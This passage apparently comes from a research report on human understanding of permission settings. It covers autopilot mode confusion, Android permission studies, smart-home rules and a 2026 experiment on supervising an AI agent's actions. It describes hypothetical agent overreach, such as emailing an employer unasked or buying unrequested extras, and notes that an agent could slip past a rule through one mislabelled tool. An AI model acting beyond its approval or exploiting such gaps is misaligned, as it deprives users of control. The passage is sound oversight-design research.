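a surprise is possible if M(w) ≠ U(w) for at least one sequence w.

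The two diagrams can differ, because a good mental model leaves out details the user can safely ignore. A mismatch matters only if it leads to a wrong prediction.

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. The captain entered 5,000 feet, which turned on "altitude capture", the function that ends a climb at the chosen height, and set the autopilot to climb at about 2,000 feet a minute. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off and turned altitude capture off, because the levelling-off mode had replaced it. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to raise the climb rate to about 4,000 feet a minute. This put the autopilot back into a climbing mode, with nothing set to stop the climb at 5,000 feet. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said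 as the aircraft passed its limit. He intervened, and it levelled off at about 5,500 feet. His explanation was wrong, because capture had been on until the autopilot turned it off.

Rushby assumes that the pilot has a simple and reasonable mental model, in which altitude capture stays on until the aircraft reaches the chosen height, unless the pilot turns it off. The two diagrams then go through these steps:

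| Event | Autopilot's mode | Capture on? | Will the aircraft stop at the chosen height? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climbing | No | No | No |
| Pilot turns capture on | Climbing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the height | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts the climb rate | Climbing | No | No | Yes |

When the autopilot changes mode on its own, it does no harm at first, and the aircraft keeps doing what the pilot expects. But turning the wheel, which a few seconds earlier would have changed only how fast the aircraft climbed to 5,000 feet, now also cancels the limit. The only sign of the mode change is that a label on one display goes blank.

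Rushby's version of the autopilot has four modes and one on/off function, so there are at most eight combinations. The pilot has four commands, fewer than the trip assistant's six actions. A program that tried every possible order of events found the failure in about a quarter of a second.

The flaw was harder to fix than to find. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already analysed the same incident by hand. Leveson's method checks a formal description of a system against a list of about 15 design features that tend to confuse operators, such as mode changes without operator input. Leveson and Palmer suggested that capture should stay on until the aircraft had reached its altitude and was holding it. When Rushby added this to his model, the program found a new mismatch, because a pilot who paused the climb would now turn capture off without realising it. He fixed that, and the program found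 another. A pilot who pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off would expect this to cancel the manoeuvre, but the aircraft would complete it. Rushby finally made the button do nothing at that stage, and the program found no more mismatches.

The repaired autopilot has the same four commands and four modes as the faulty one, and differs only in the rules for moving between states. A designer who counted commands would have rated the two versions the same, although only the faulty one could mislead a sensible pilot, at least in this model.

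Rushby also modelled a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether capture is on. He added a light that shows its true state and had the pilot check it before every action. In the repaired design, this was enough to keep the pilot's expectations correct after each of her own actions. Real pilots may not use a light so reliably. Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that people can look directly at an indication without noticing or understanding it. Some displays also leave out information the user needs. Rushby cites work by Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann on an autopilot whose pilots could not accurately predict what certain actions would do.

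The analysis can show possible surprises but not how often they happen. No people took part in it, and the pilot's mental model is an informed guess. Rushby also says he doesn't know whether his description matches the real autopilot, since he wanted only to explain the method.

Two of his other suggestions apply directly to smaller, more standard action sets. The first is to judge a system's complexity by the simplest mental model that can keep track of it. If that model needs many states, the system may be too complex for people to operate reliably, however few buttons it has. The second is to take the mental model people learned on one aircraft and test it against another, to find where their habits will mislead them. The same check would work for two mail services that both have a "delete" command. It would show whether the command behaves the same way in both, including in less common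 states, such as when the bin is full.

The number of modes still matters, because users have to track each one. Sarter and Woods advise designers to reduce both the number and the complexity of modes, and ten of the reports in their survey included complaints about having too many ways to do the same job. But a designer can also shorten a list of commands by giving the remaining ones more meanings, as on the universal remote. Users then have just as much to learn, with fewer commands to remind them of it.

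### An agent's permission setting as a mode

Many agents have a setting that determines whether an action runs immediately, waits for the user's approval or is blocked. This setting is a mode, because the same request has a different result under each option. If the traveller types "tell the hotel we'll be late", the trip assistant might send the message, show it to her first or refuse. She may not be able to tell which from the setting's name, as the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting showed.

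A design with only two modes can reproduce the altitude problem. Suppose the assistant asks before it sends anything, and its approval request has two buttons, "allow once" and "allow for this trip". The traveller wants it to sort out a late arrival with the hotel, so she taps the second button. She believes she has approved messages to the hotel, but the software has recorded approval for all messages until the trip is over. As long as the assistant writes only to the hotel, she has no reason to suspect a difference. Then, without asking her, it emails her employer to move a meeting. The only sign is the missing request, and the pilots in the simulator were slow to notice when something they expected did not appear.

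She can also make the opposite mistake. If the setting blocks outgoing messages and the assistant mentions this only in a long summary, she may arrive at midnight thinking the hotel knows. Either way, she probably finds out from the consequences, as flight crews do. But she can't take back an email her employer has read, whereas a crew that has climbed 500 feet too high can usually descend.

Permission settings can also change without a command from the user. A product might restore an old setting when a user reopens a conversation, or an administrator might change the default. If a second AI model judges which actions need approval, the user could be asked to approve one message and not the next, even if she changed nothing. An assistant with a single "send" action would still have this problem. Removing "send" would solve it, but so would using a rule that never changes by itself and labelling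 each message with what will happen to it.

The cockpit studies can't show how often users of agents lose track in this way. Unlike pilots, most people get no training with an agent and have no colleague beside them to check its settings. But they face only three or four permission modes, compared with dozens for pilots, and they can usually stop and think.

The comparison also has a technical weakness. An autopilot follows fixed rules, so Rushby could draw a complete diagram of the relevant part. A language model has no such diagram in which every case could be checked, and it may respond to the same request with a different action the next day. If "ask me first" is only an instruction typed into the conversation, the traveller has no setting to check.

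When ordinary software enforces the setting, though, much of the method carries over. Rushby let the aircraft approach and reach its altitude at any moment and in any order, including physically impossible ones, rather than modelling its flight in detail. A design that passed this test would also be safe under the narrower range of real events. An engineer could likewise assume that a language model might propose any action at any time, then search for a sequence in which the software runs something the user expects to be asked about. If the search found none, the result would hold however erratically the language model behaved, provided the engineer had guessed the user's expectations correctly.

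## Did a fixed list of permissions help phone users judge their apps?

Long before people had AI agents, Google made every Android app use the same list of permissions. An app needs a permission to use the camera or read text messages, for example, and the phone blocks access without it. Each permission has the same name in every app. Google thus standardised the labels and enforced the limits together, for a huge number of non-experts. By July 2011, people had downloaded more than six billion apps from its store. Nobody ran the same apps without permissions for comparison, so the studies can show how well people understood the permissions but not how much the permissions helped them.

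### 134 permissions

Android had 134 permissions when Felt, Ha and colleagues examined it for *Android Permissions* (2012). Just before installing an app, the user saw a page listing the permissions it requested. Each entry had a large heading for the general category, a small label for the specific permission, and a longer explanation that appeared only if the user tapped the entry. The user could accept the whole list or cancel.

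The researchers analysed this page with a model of how warnings work. Suppose a coupon app asks for permission to send text messages. For the warning to work, the user has to notice the request, understand that the app could run up her phone bill, believe the warning, care about it, and then cancel the installation. Even if half the users who reached each step got through it, only about 3% would get through all five.

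Felt and colleagues tested whether Android users noticed, understood and acted on app permissions. They surveyed 308 users recruited through advertisements inside apps, and watched another 25 choose and install apps in a coffee shop. They didn't tell the 25 that the study was about security.

About 17% of people in each study looked at the permissions. In the coffee shop study, 4 of the 24 people whose behaviour was counted looked at them. Another ten knew about the list but ignored it, and the other ten did not know it existed.

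Users also understood permissions poorly. Of the 302 survey respondents who answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allowed, eight (3%) got all three right. To get a question right, a respondent had to tick every correct option and no wrong ones. Only 21% of answers met that standard, but 53% included at least one correct option. Many people therefore had a rough idea of what a permission covered but were wrong about its limits.

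The headings caused some of these mistakes. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money", which is close to "spend money", one of the consequence categories in Yan's experiment. Among people who saw this question, 35% correctly ticked "Place phone calls" and 32% ticked "Charge purchases to your credit card", which the permission did not allow. In the coffee shop, 29% of the descriptions people gave of permissions were too broad, nearly always because of the heading. One participant saw the permission to read his contacts under the heading "Personal Information" and concluded that the app could get his passwords.

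Someone who thinks every app can do dangerous things has little reason to read the details of any particular app. Felt and colleagues still wanted to keep the headings, with better names, because eight permissions under three headings look like only three warnings.

Their best evidence for a shorter list came from asking the 25 participants whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Only nine answered correctly. Of the 21 whose app lacked permission to send texts, 11 thought it could, often because they assumed that "Phone calls" or "Network communication" included texting. One of the 11 had written some Android software. To work out that an app can't do something, a user has to know that a separate permission for it exists, and nobody could be expected to remember 134 permissions. The researchers therefore recommended cutting the list to a size that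 people could remember.

This argument applies well to the trip assistant. If its user knows all six of its actions, she can tell that it cannot change her bank password. But Felt and colleagues did not test a shorter list, and three of the four participants whose app had permission to send messages said that it couldn't send them. One of those three had just had the permission explained to her.

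In the survey, 57% of respondents said they had at least once decided against an app because of its permissions. When the researchers asked for details in the coffee shop, only 5 of 25 people could describe such a case, and 2 of those 5 did very badly on the comprehension test.

Five of the 25 participants both paid some attention to permissions and understood them reasonably well. Felt and colleagues suggest that this fifth might be enough, because they could warn everyone else in reviews, and six participants had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. Reviews would help an AI agent's users less. One alert reviewer can expose a coupon app that collects contacts, because it collects them from all its users, but no reviewer will have seen the email that the trip assistant is about to write to one traveller's employer.

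### Asking during use

iPhones have shown permission requests while an app is running since 2012, and Android switched to this approach in 2015. Each request now appears when the app first needs a permission, so a request for the camera usually comes just after the user has tried to take a photo. Android also grouped the permissions that need a user's approval, with 11 groups by 2019, and the user allows or denies each group as a whole.

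In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks on their own phones and questioned them right after they granted or refused a permission. Participants granted 84% of requests. The most common reason for refusing was that they thought the app shouldn't need the permission (41% of refusals). Two other reasons were almost as common: they expected the app to work without the permission, and they knew they could grant it later.

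*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) repeated much of this with 1,719 people in ten countries and regions over 30 days. It recorded about 36,000 decisions, 16.7% of them refusals. The average refusal rate ranged from 12% in the United States to 33% in Hong Kong, although people everywhere answered the same kinds of request.

Neither study had a record of which requests were harmful, so we can't tell from the refusal rates whether people refused the right ones. Cao and colleagues did ask people whether they had expected each request. People refused 27% of the requests that surprised them and 12% of those they expected. If every surprising request had been harmful and every expected one harmless, these rates would give a d′ of about 0.55, compared with 2.1 for the careful reviewer of the trip assistant. Many surprising requests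 are harmless, so this comparison only illustrates the size of the difference.

People were poor at predicting what an app would ask for. Cao and colleagues had people who were installing an app choose the permissions they thought it required from the full list of 11 groups. For the six most requested groups, the results imply that people foresaw roughly 40% to 65% of the requests that apps went on to make, but only about 8% to 23% of the requests they predicted were ever made. The list was quick to read, but it did not give people an accurate picture of a particular app. They did better once they had used the app, and expected 72% of requests by the time these appeared.

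Both studies fit a finding that *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) reports from earlier research: people decide on a permission mainly by whether it suits the app's purpose. This works well when a torch app asks to read contacts, but less well for a general-purpose agent, because almost any permission could suit some errand. The trip assistant has a plausible reason to read mail, see the calendar, know the user's location and use her saved card, so a request for any of these would look normal even if the current task didn't need it.

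### What the groups hid

Merging permissions made the requests shorter and less exact. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, showed 359 phone users the wording of real requests and asked what an app could do if they agreed. Each person answered questions about four permission groups, and 6.1% of participants (3.9% of Android users) got everything right.

These scores look similar to the 3% from 2012, but they can't be compared fairly because the 2012 test asked three questions about single permissions and the later one asked four about whole groups. On individual questions, Android users in the later study gave a fully correct answer about 38% of the time on average across ten groups, compared with 21% in the earlier study. That may be progress, or the later participants, who were paid workers on Mechanical Turk, may have read more carefully than the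 earlier ones, who had tapped on an advertisement for a free song.

Their mistakes followed the wording closely. Android users mostly recognised whatever the request mentioned and missed the other powers that came with it:

| Permission group | What most people knew the app could do | What most people missed |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | Make calls (79%) | Read the phone's unique ID (24% knew) |
| Contacts | Read contacts (90%) | Save a new contact (33% knew) |
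| Call log | Read the call history (89%) | Add a call record (37% knew) |

For two of these permission groups, people took "access" to mean reading when it also covered writing. A heading such as "access private information" on an agent's settings page could mislead people in the same way if the tools under it can also change that information. The phone's unique ID, which companies can use to track people, posed a different problem because people could not guess from a request to "make and manage phone calls" that it was included.

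Shen and colleagues report that people understood larger permission groups less well. About 80% of Android users correctly described the location group, which contained one permission, and 10% correctly described the phone group, which contained at least five. The correlation between group size and correct answers is strong, at −0.885, but it seems to rest on averages for four group sizes and isn't statistically significant (p = 0.114). The marking also works against large groups, because someone with an 80% chance of being right about any one permission would have only a 33% chance of being right about all five. Still, a user who approves a group approves every permission in it, so the harder test fairly reflects what she needs to understand when permissions are merged.

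Grouping permissions also prevents a user from choosing exactly what to allow. Three separate permissions can be set in eight ways, but a group containing all three can be set in only two, allowed or denied. If reading and adding contacts are in the same group, she can't let an app read her contacts without also letting it add new ones.

An extra option seems to have helped people understand one permission better. In 2017 Apple added an option to its location request that allowed access only while the app was in use. In Shen and colleagues' survey, 83% of iPhone users understood that "Always allow" let an app track their location in the background. A 2013 study had found that only 17% of people knew that background apps could have the same powers as the one on the screen. The two studies asked different people different questions, so the new option may not account for the whole change. But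 it showed people a distinction they would otherwise have had to know about already. In Cao and colleagues' study, on Android phones that offered such an option, two thirds of those who granted location access limited it to when the app was in use.

The switch to the new system created a mode problem like the one that troubled pilots. Newer apps received no permissions at installation and asked for them later, but Android kept supporting old apps, which received all their permissions at installation and never asked again. Shen and colleagues collected the settings of 4,636 Android users in 2018 and found that 62% had at least one old app. When the researchers showed people the notice that appeared before installing an old app, 38% wrongly expected the app to ask them for permissions later.

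Developers can add a sentence explaining why they want a permission, and this is the least standardised part of the request. In Cao and colleagues' data, users refused half as often when an app gave an explanation (7.1% against 15.4%), and the difference remained after controlling for the type of permission and for differences between people and apps. But earlier research they cite found that many such explanations were incorrect. On iPhones the explanation appears inside the system's own request, and 55% of the iPhone users Shen and colleagues surveyed did not know that the developer had written it. The descriptions of agent tools have the same weakness.

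Knowing what a permission covers seemed to affect what people chose. In a second survey by Shen and colleagues, 1,200 people decided whether to grant permissions to three imaginary apps. In five of six comparisons, those who understood the permission were less likely to grant it, though only three differences were statistically significant. Among Android users, for example, 74% of those who understood the location permission allowed it for a utility company's app, compared with 83% of those who didn't. The gap is modest, and people who understand permissions may be warier to begin with.

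### Standard labels for privacy policies

Better evidence for standardisation comes from research on privacy policies, because researchers could give different people the same information in different formats. Kelley, Cesca and colleagues designed a "nutrition label" for websites, a table that shows what data a company collects and what it does with it. The table always uses the same four symbols in the same places. They randomly assigned 764 people to one of five formats: the full table, a shorter table, a short standardised text, an ordinary full-length policy, or a "layered" policy with a summary on top. Everyone answered 15 questions about what the policies allowed (their summary of the study is in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Papers for Policy Makers*, 2010).

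People who saw any of the three standardised formats answered significantly more questions correctly than those who read the full-length policy, and they were 26% to 32% faster. The standardised text also did well, so the benefit didn't depend on using a table. Kelley and colleagues credit "holistic standardization", meaning fixed wording and layout that leave no room for vague language.

However, the standardised versions were also shorter and clearer than the policies written by lawyers, and the experiment did not include an equally short and clear policy without a standard format. Some of the gain may therefore come from brevity. People still had trouble comparing two companies or combining several facts. Those who read a single policy said they were confident they understood it whichever format they had, although accuracy differed between formats.

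*A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies* tested layered policies, a standardised list of bullet points and ordinary text on 749 internet users, with policies from six companies. People worked faster with the standardised formats but could not reliably understand the companies' practices in any of the three formats. A standard format seems to help people find a fact they have been told to look for. But agent users are seldom told what to look for, and most participants in Felt and colleagues' study didn't look at the permissions.

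### Getting used to the question

When Google designed the first Android system, it tried to avoid habituation, the decline in attention to a prompt that someone sees repeatedly. It showed all the permissions at installation because it feared that people who saw too many requests would start saying "OK" to all of them. Users dismissed the installation page just as readily. About 90% of apps displayed permission warnings, and of the ten coffee-shop participants who knew about the list but ignored it, three said they used to read it. Another participant had once worried about apps knowing her location, but so many requested it that she gradually stopped worrying.

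Felt and colleagues recommended hiding any warning that did not describe a clear risk, such as the one for connecting to a Bluetooth device, because people learn from harmless warnings that warnings in general don't matter. They also cite earlier work on web browsers that advised designers to make severe warnings look different from minor ones. In *How To Ask For Permission*, Egelman, Finifter and colleagues (2012) went further by proposing guidelines for choosing a different way of asking for each kind of permission. Their preliminary evaluation suggested that people would see fewer warnings under these guidelines.

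It is hard to say whether people have become more careless about permission requests that appear while they are using an app. The overall refusal rates in 2017 and in 2019–20 were almost the same, 16% and 16.7%. But the first study took place only in the United States, and Americans in the second refused 12% of requests. The two studies recruited participants differently, so the lower rate need not mean that Americans had become more careless. People do sometimes just want the request to disappear, which Bonné and colleagues' participants gave as a reason for 13% of their refusals.

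Phone users seldom face permission requests, which may be the more important finding for AI agents. Participants in Cao and colleagues' study made about 21 permission decisions each in 30 days, and those in Bonné and colleagues' study made about 17 each in six weeks. If an agent asked about each of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day, its user would face about as many requests in a day as a phone user faces in a month. Results from phones therefore probably overstate how much attention people would give to an agent that asks every time. There is now direct evidence on this question from agent products.

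### Letting the user's own action grant access

Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, in *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), proposed getting rid of most requests. Someone who presses a camera button obviously wants to take a picture, so asking her whether the app may use the camera only teaches her to ignore the question. In their design, the press itself grants the permission:

1. The operating system supplies a camera button, and the app's developer places it somewhere on the app's screen.
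2. The system activates the button only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds. This stops a malicious app from covering it with a false label or making it appear just as the user is about to tap.
3. When the user presses it, the system checks that the press came from a physical device such as the touchscreen, and not from software.
4. The app can then take a picture.

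Under the older system, an app with the camera permission could use the camera at any time, including when nobody was looking at the screen. Under the newer one, the user grants access by doing something she already understands, so she doesn't need to learn a list of permissions.

The design depends on people recognising the buttons, which brings back the conflict between a standard vocabulary and a precise one. Developers might want to label the same location button "search nearby", "find deals" or "check in here". A dishonest developer who could draw the button freely could disguise it as something harmless, but if developers couldn't change it at all, they might ask for permanent access instead so that they could design their own. Roesner and colleagues suggest letting developers choose from a few fixed colours and sizes, which they found would be enough for most of the existing Android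 apps they looked at.

They also ran two user studies, with 139 and 186 people, and concluded that their design matched people's expectations better than the systems of the time. For example, people expected text they had copied to stay private until they pasted it, but phones let any app read it. The studies are evidence about people's mental models, but they don't show that people would catch more bad actions.

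The check that a press is physical would be especially useful with agents, because an agent that can operate a screen could otherwise press the button itself. The trip assistant might write a message to the hotel and leave the traveller to press the system's "send" button. Her press would show that she wanted to send a message, but not that she had read it or noticed the wrong date. Roesner and colleagues set this problem aside because their design controls which app gets access and when, but does not check the content.

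The larger difficulty is that people use agents so that they don't have to press the buttons themselves. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* recommends dropping separate permission requests for resources that apps mostly use in response to the user's own actions, and asking separately about anything apps do in the background. An agent that rebooks a cancelled flight overnight works almost entirely in the background, so its user would have to set a rule before going to bed or be woken to approve the booking.

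## Can people without training govern an agent with a few plain rules?

Millions of people already set rules for machines to follow later, as the traveller with the cancelled flight would have to do before going to bed. These rules often control lamps, locks and thermostats. Services such as IFTTT, short for "if this, then that", let people pair a trigger with an action, such as turning the lights on when the doorbell rings. The vocabulary is small, ordinary software carries out the rules, and users need no programming skills. If people misread even these rules, they may well misread an agent's rules too.

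### Rules for lamps and thermostats

In *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (2015), Huang and Cakmak trace many mistakes to differences that the words "if" and "then" don't show. A trigger can be an event, like the doorbell ringing, or a state that lasts for a while, like rain. Some actions, like brewing coffee, finish by themselves, while others, like turning on the lights, last until something reverses them.

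Researchers showed rules to 60 workers on Mechanical Turk, about half of whom had never programmed, and asked what would happen. For a rule beginning "if it turns 10:00 am", 53 of the 60 expected the action at exactly that time. The researchers read "if it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm" to mean that the action starts at 3:00, but 46 people thought it could start at any point in the hour.

People also disagreed about whether lights that a rule had turned on would go off again. Nothing in the rule turns them off. When the trigger was an event, 56% of answers were that the lights would stay on. When the trigger was a state, such as rain, only 33% were, probably because many people expected the lights to go off when the rain stopped.

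The confusion remained when people wrote the rules themselves. In a second study, 42 people had to write rules to keep a thermostat off unless the temperature outside fell below 40°F, and to set it to 72°F when it did. Thirty-three wrote a rule to turn the heating on but no rule to turn it off again, and only six wrote both. In another task, participants had to arrange for an email to be sent on days when they got to work on time. Half combined "I arrive at work" with "it turns 9:00 am", which works only for someone who arrives at exactly 9:00.

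A permission can be ambiguous in the same way. If the traveller tells her assistant, "While I'm in Lisbon, message the hotel without asking", she probably expects the permission to end with the trip, but the software may leave it on until she changes it.

*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019) sorts such problems into ten classes of bug. Its 153 participants saw ready-made rules, half of which contained a bug. Bugs in most of the classes made it harder for participants to predict what a rule would do.

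Research by Zancanaro (2022) suggests that people distinguish the two kinds of trigger better when rules use "when" for events and "while" for states. It also offers some evidence that people get better at spotting faulty rules after reading how the software evaluates rules. Similarly, an explanation helped people with Kieras and Bovair's control panel, although the controls stayed the same.

Permission rules differ from these instructions because they mostly set limits. A rule such as "Never spend money" leaves the agent to work out everything else. McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of how well people can state limits, in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*. They asked 174 smart-home users, 84% of whom had no computing experience, to complete sentences such as "I never want ___" by choosing from menus.

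Success ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the sentence pattern and the goal. When the goal was to keep the windows closed in the rain, 98% of people given the pattern "I [always/never] want ___" completed it correctly, compared with 37% of those given "___ and ___ should [always/never] occur together". When the goal was to keep a room cool at night, the best pattern worked for 62% of people and the worst for nobody. The researchers tested only nine patterns, so a small set of plainly worded patterns did not by itself make limits easy to express.

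Simple rules can also have unintended effects when combined. McCall and colleagues describe one rule that unlocks the door when the user nears home and another that turns off the security camera when the door is unlocked. Together, they stop the camera recording whenever the user comes home. In a companion survey of 273 people, participants read a definition and an example of such a chain, then had to say which of four programs contained one. Only 37% chose correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

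A designer of permission rules for agents can avoid much of this by leaving out timing and making sure no rule triggers another. Yan's experiment used rules of that kind.

### Four rules for a simulated day

In August 2026, Yan recruited adults in the United States who did not work in the software industry and had them supervise the simulated day of 18 actions. The assistant sorted out an inbox and calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon and finished the travel plans in the evening. After exclusions, 113 people remained in three groups:

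- **Approve each action (34 people).** The participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review (44 people).** An AI model had judged each action beforehand. It let 8 run and referred 10 to the participant, including all 7 overreach actions.
- **Standing rules (35 people).** The participant first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of the four consequence categories. Software then applied those choices.

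Everyone saw the same plain descriptions, such as "Read your recent bank transactions", and could open a small window to see the tool's technical name. Participants in the rules group could choose one of three answers for each of four categories, which made 3⁴ = 81 policies possible.

| Average per person | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
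| Requests to answer | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including rule-setting | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for differences between actions and the order in which they appeared, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), which left about 1.4 more unwanted actions unblocked per person in a single day. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

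The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but they did not reliably save time, because setting them up took some of the time they saved. Yan expects the saving to grow with longer use, since people set the rules only once.

People who approved each action told good actions from bad ones fairly well. They completed 94.1% of the required actions, wrongly stopping about 6%, and stopped 59.6% of the overreach. Pooling everyone's decisions gives a d′ of about 1.8, not far below the 2.1 for the imaginary careful reviewer in the trip assistant example. Required work also went through at a high rate in the rules group, so the group that let more overreach through did not get much more useful work done in exchange.

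### Most people chose "ask"

The 35 people in the rules group set 140 rules between them, and 114 of these (81%) were "ask me first". Ten rules allowed a whole category and 16 forbade one. Sixteen people chose "ask me first" for all four categories, which left them with 13 requests to answer during the day.

Their rules therefore decided few actions in advance. Of the 245 overreach actions the group faced (7 per person), "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 went back to the participants, who approved 133 and refused 66. Participants had personally approved most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

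They approved overreach more readily than the other groups did, and this held for every one of the seven actions:

| Share of requests approved | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
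| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

These approvals account for the whole shortfall. If the rules group had approved each kind of request only as often as the people who reviewed every action, about 81 of its 199 requests would have gone through instead of 133. The group would then have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than the group without rules did.

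The percentages in the last column are probably a little high, because the people most likely to refuse a request to read their messages may have chosen "never" and so not received one. This can't explain the overall result, because the 39.6% covers every overreach action, including those that the "never" rules stopped.

It is unclear why people approved more. Setting rules may have felt like a precaution that made each later request seem safer, but Yan did not ask participants for their reasons. Some participants changed their minds. Before the simulated day, everyone answered questions about similar situations, such as whether an assistant should buy an optional pass they hadn't asked for. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group answered "never", set the category to "ask" and later received the matching request. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

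Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, and their ratings of control, effort, uncertainty and understanding did not differ reliably between groups. A company that judged its permission settings by customer satisfaction would therefore have had no reason to prefer the design that blocked 50% more.

### Why "ask" was a reasonable choice

The four categories describe what an action does, but whether it is overreach depends on what the user asked for. Most of the categories therefore contained both wanted and unwanted actions:

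| Category | Required actions | Overreach actions | People choosing "ask", of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend money | 1 | 2 | 31 |
| Send or publish information | 3 | 2 | 31 |
| Delete something | 2 | 1 | 29 |
| Access private information | 0 | 2 | 23 |
| None of the four | 5 | 0 | No rule |

Someone who chose "never" for all four would have stopped all 7 overreach actions, but also 6 of the 11 required ones, including the $35 ride to the airport. Someone who chose "allow" for spending would have got the ride, but also the insurance and the lounge pass. No combination of "allow" and "never" would have permitted every required action and blocked every overreach action.

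Private information was the exception, since "never" would have blocked two overreach actions with no downside. Only ten people chose it, but participants were setting the rule before seeing the day it would apply to, and they could easily imagine needing the assistant to look something up in their messages.

Narrower rules would fit better, for example "spend up to $40 on transport" or "write only to people I have named". Yan suggests the software could propose such a rule after a user has approved several messages to the same person. Before she picks "ask", it could also show her which requests she would have to answer. For actions she can reverse, the assistant could go ahead after a short countdown unless she stopped it. The experiment tested none of these ideas, and each more specific rule brings back some of the difficulty people had with thermostats.

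### How far the experiment carries

Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruited more participants for the rules group alone. These later recruits could have differed from the rest. Among the 94 eligible people who took part before then, the rules group fell 25 points short of the group that approved each action, so the extra recruits did not create the shortfall. Only 16 of those 94 had written rules, so the estimate is uncertain (roughly 10 to 40 points).

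The rules group made some decisions earlier, made them about categories instead of single actions, and saw fewer requests afterwards. Because the groups differed in all these ways at once, Yan can't say which difference was to blame for the result. The automated reviewer was also hard to outperform, because it consistently referred every overreach action to the user.

No real money or messages were at stake, which may have made people more willing to approve a lounge pass, though this applied to all three groups. Overreach is also not necessarily harmful. Most people in every group were happy for the assistant to call the airport, even though the task didn't require it, and some would presumably have appreciated the call.

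The experiment tested whether people can use a few standard categories to control an agent. Its most important limit for judging smaller action sets is that the agent attempted the same 18 actions in every group, so the experiment does not show whether people would oversee an agent better if it could do less. It also did not compare standard categories with inconsistent ones.

Participants could limit their agent with a "never" rule, which removes a whole category of actions, and they did so in 16 of 140 cases. This hints that, if most customers behave the same way, they will get a smaller action set only when a company builds it in or makes it the default.

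### Sorting tools into categories

A rule such as "never delete anything" only works if the software can identify which tools delete things. In the simulated day, Yan had sorted all 18 actions by hand, but in the middle of a task, a real agent may encounter new tools that nobody has sorted.

To test whether software could do the sorting, Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and picked 120, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labelled each of the 120 by what it does, how sensitive its data is and whether it affects anyone or anything beyond the user's own files and accounts. Their labels agreed closely, which suggests that the categories make sense to people.

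The automatic version works in four steps:

1. A program between the agent and the server intercepts the server's list of tools.
2. A language model reads each tool's name, description and expected inputs, and assigns labels.
3. The program stores the labels.
4. When the agent calls a tool, the program checks the labels against the user's rules and then forwards the call, blocks it or asks her. If several rules apply, the strictest one wins.

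The language model makes its judgement in the second step, and ordinary code then enforces the result, even if the model has labelled something wrongly.

On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the language model correctly identified the main action for 90% and the complete set of action labels for 69%. The complete set matters because a tool whose main job is to move files may also be able to delete them. Simpler methods did worse. Searching for telling words such as "delete" found the complete set for 43% of all 120 tools, compared with 72.5% for the language model.

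Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and stopped 4% of those they should have allowed. Referring doubtful cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions from 4% to 7%. The improvement was small because the model was usually confident even when it was wrong, so only 3 of the 120 tools were doubtful enough to refer.

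The labels could also change from one run to the next. Yan had the model label ten clear tools and ten difficult ones ten times each. The model gave the clear tools the same labels every time, but it gave five of the difficult ones different action labels on different runs. A user's rule might therefore cover a tool on one installation but not on another.

A 14% miss rate is serious for someone whose agent has many tools. If ten of the tools can delete something and errors are independent, the chance that the rule misses at least one is 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or about 78%. An agent looking for a way to finish its task needs only one missed tool to get around the rule. The test set was harder than an average collection of tools, so the real rate may be lower. But all the descriptions in the test were honest, and a malicious developer could write one to mislead the model.

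Some tools can't be sorted correctly without checking what each call does. A command line can read a file in one call and erase it in the next, so any single label for it will sometimes be wrong. Yan's prototype does not inspect individual calls.

This gives a practical reason for combining restriction with standard categories. A company can check six narrow tools by hand, as Yan did with 18 actions, and users can then take "never delete" literally. With thousands of tools from unknown developers, the same setting depends on a language model's prediction about what each tool does. Users can't tell which case applies to them.

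### What current products let people decide

Few people could write standing rules of this kind for the agents they used in mid-2026. Michael and Roesner's survey covers each stage between a user's wishes and the agent's behaviour: how the user states a rule, how the system turns it into something a computer can check, and what then enforces it. The 21 proposals mainly aimed to demand little effort from users, express rules precisely and formally, and enforce them with something more dependable than another AI model.

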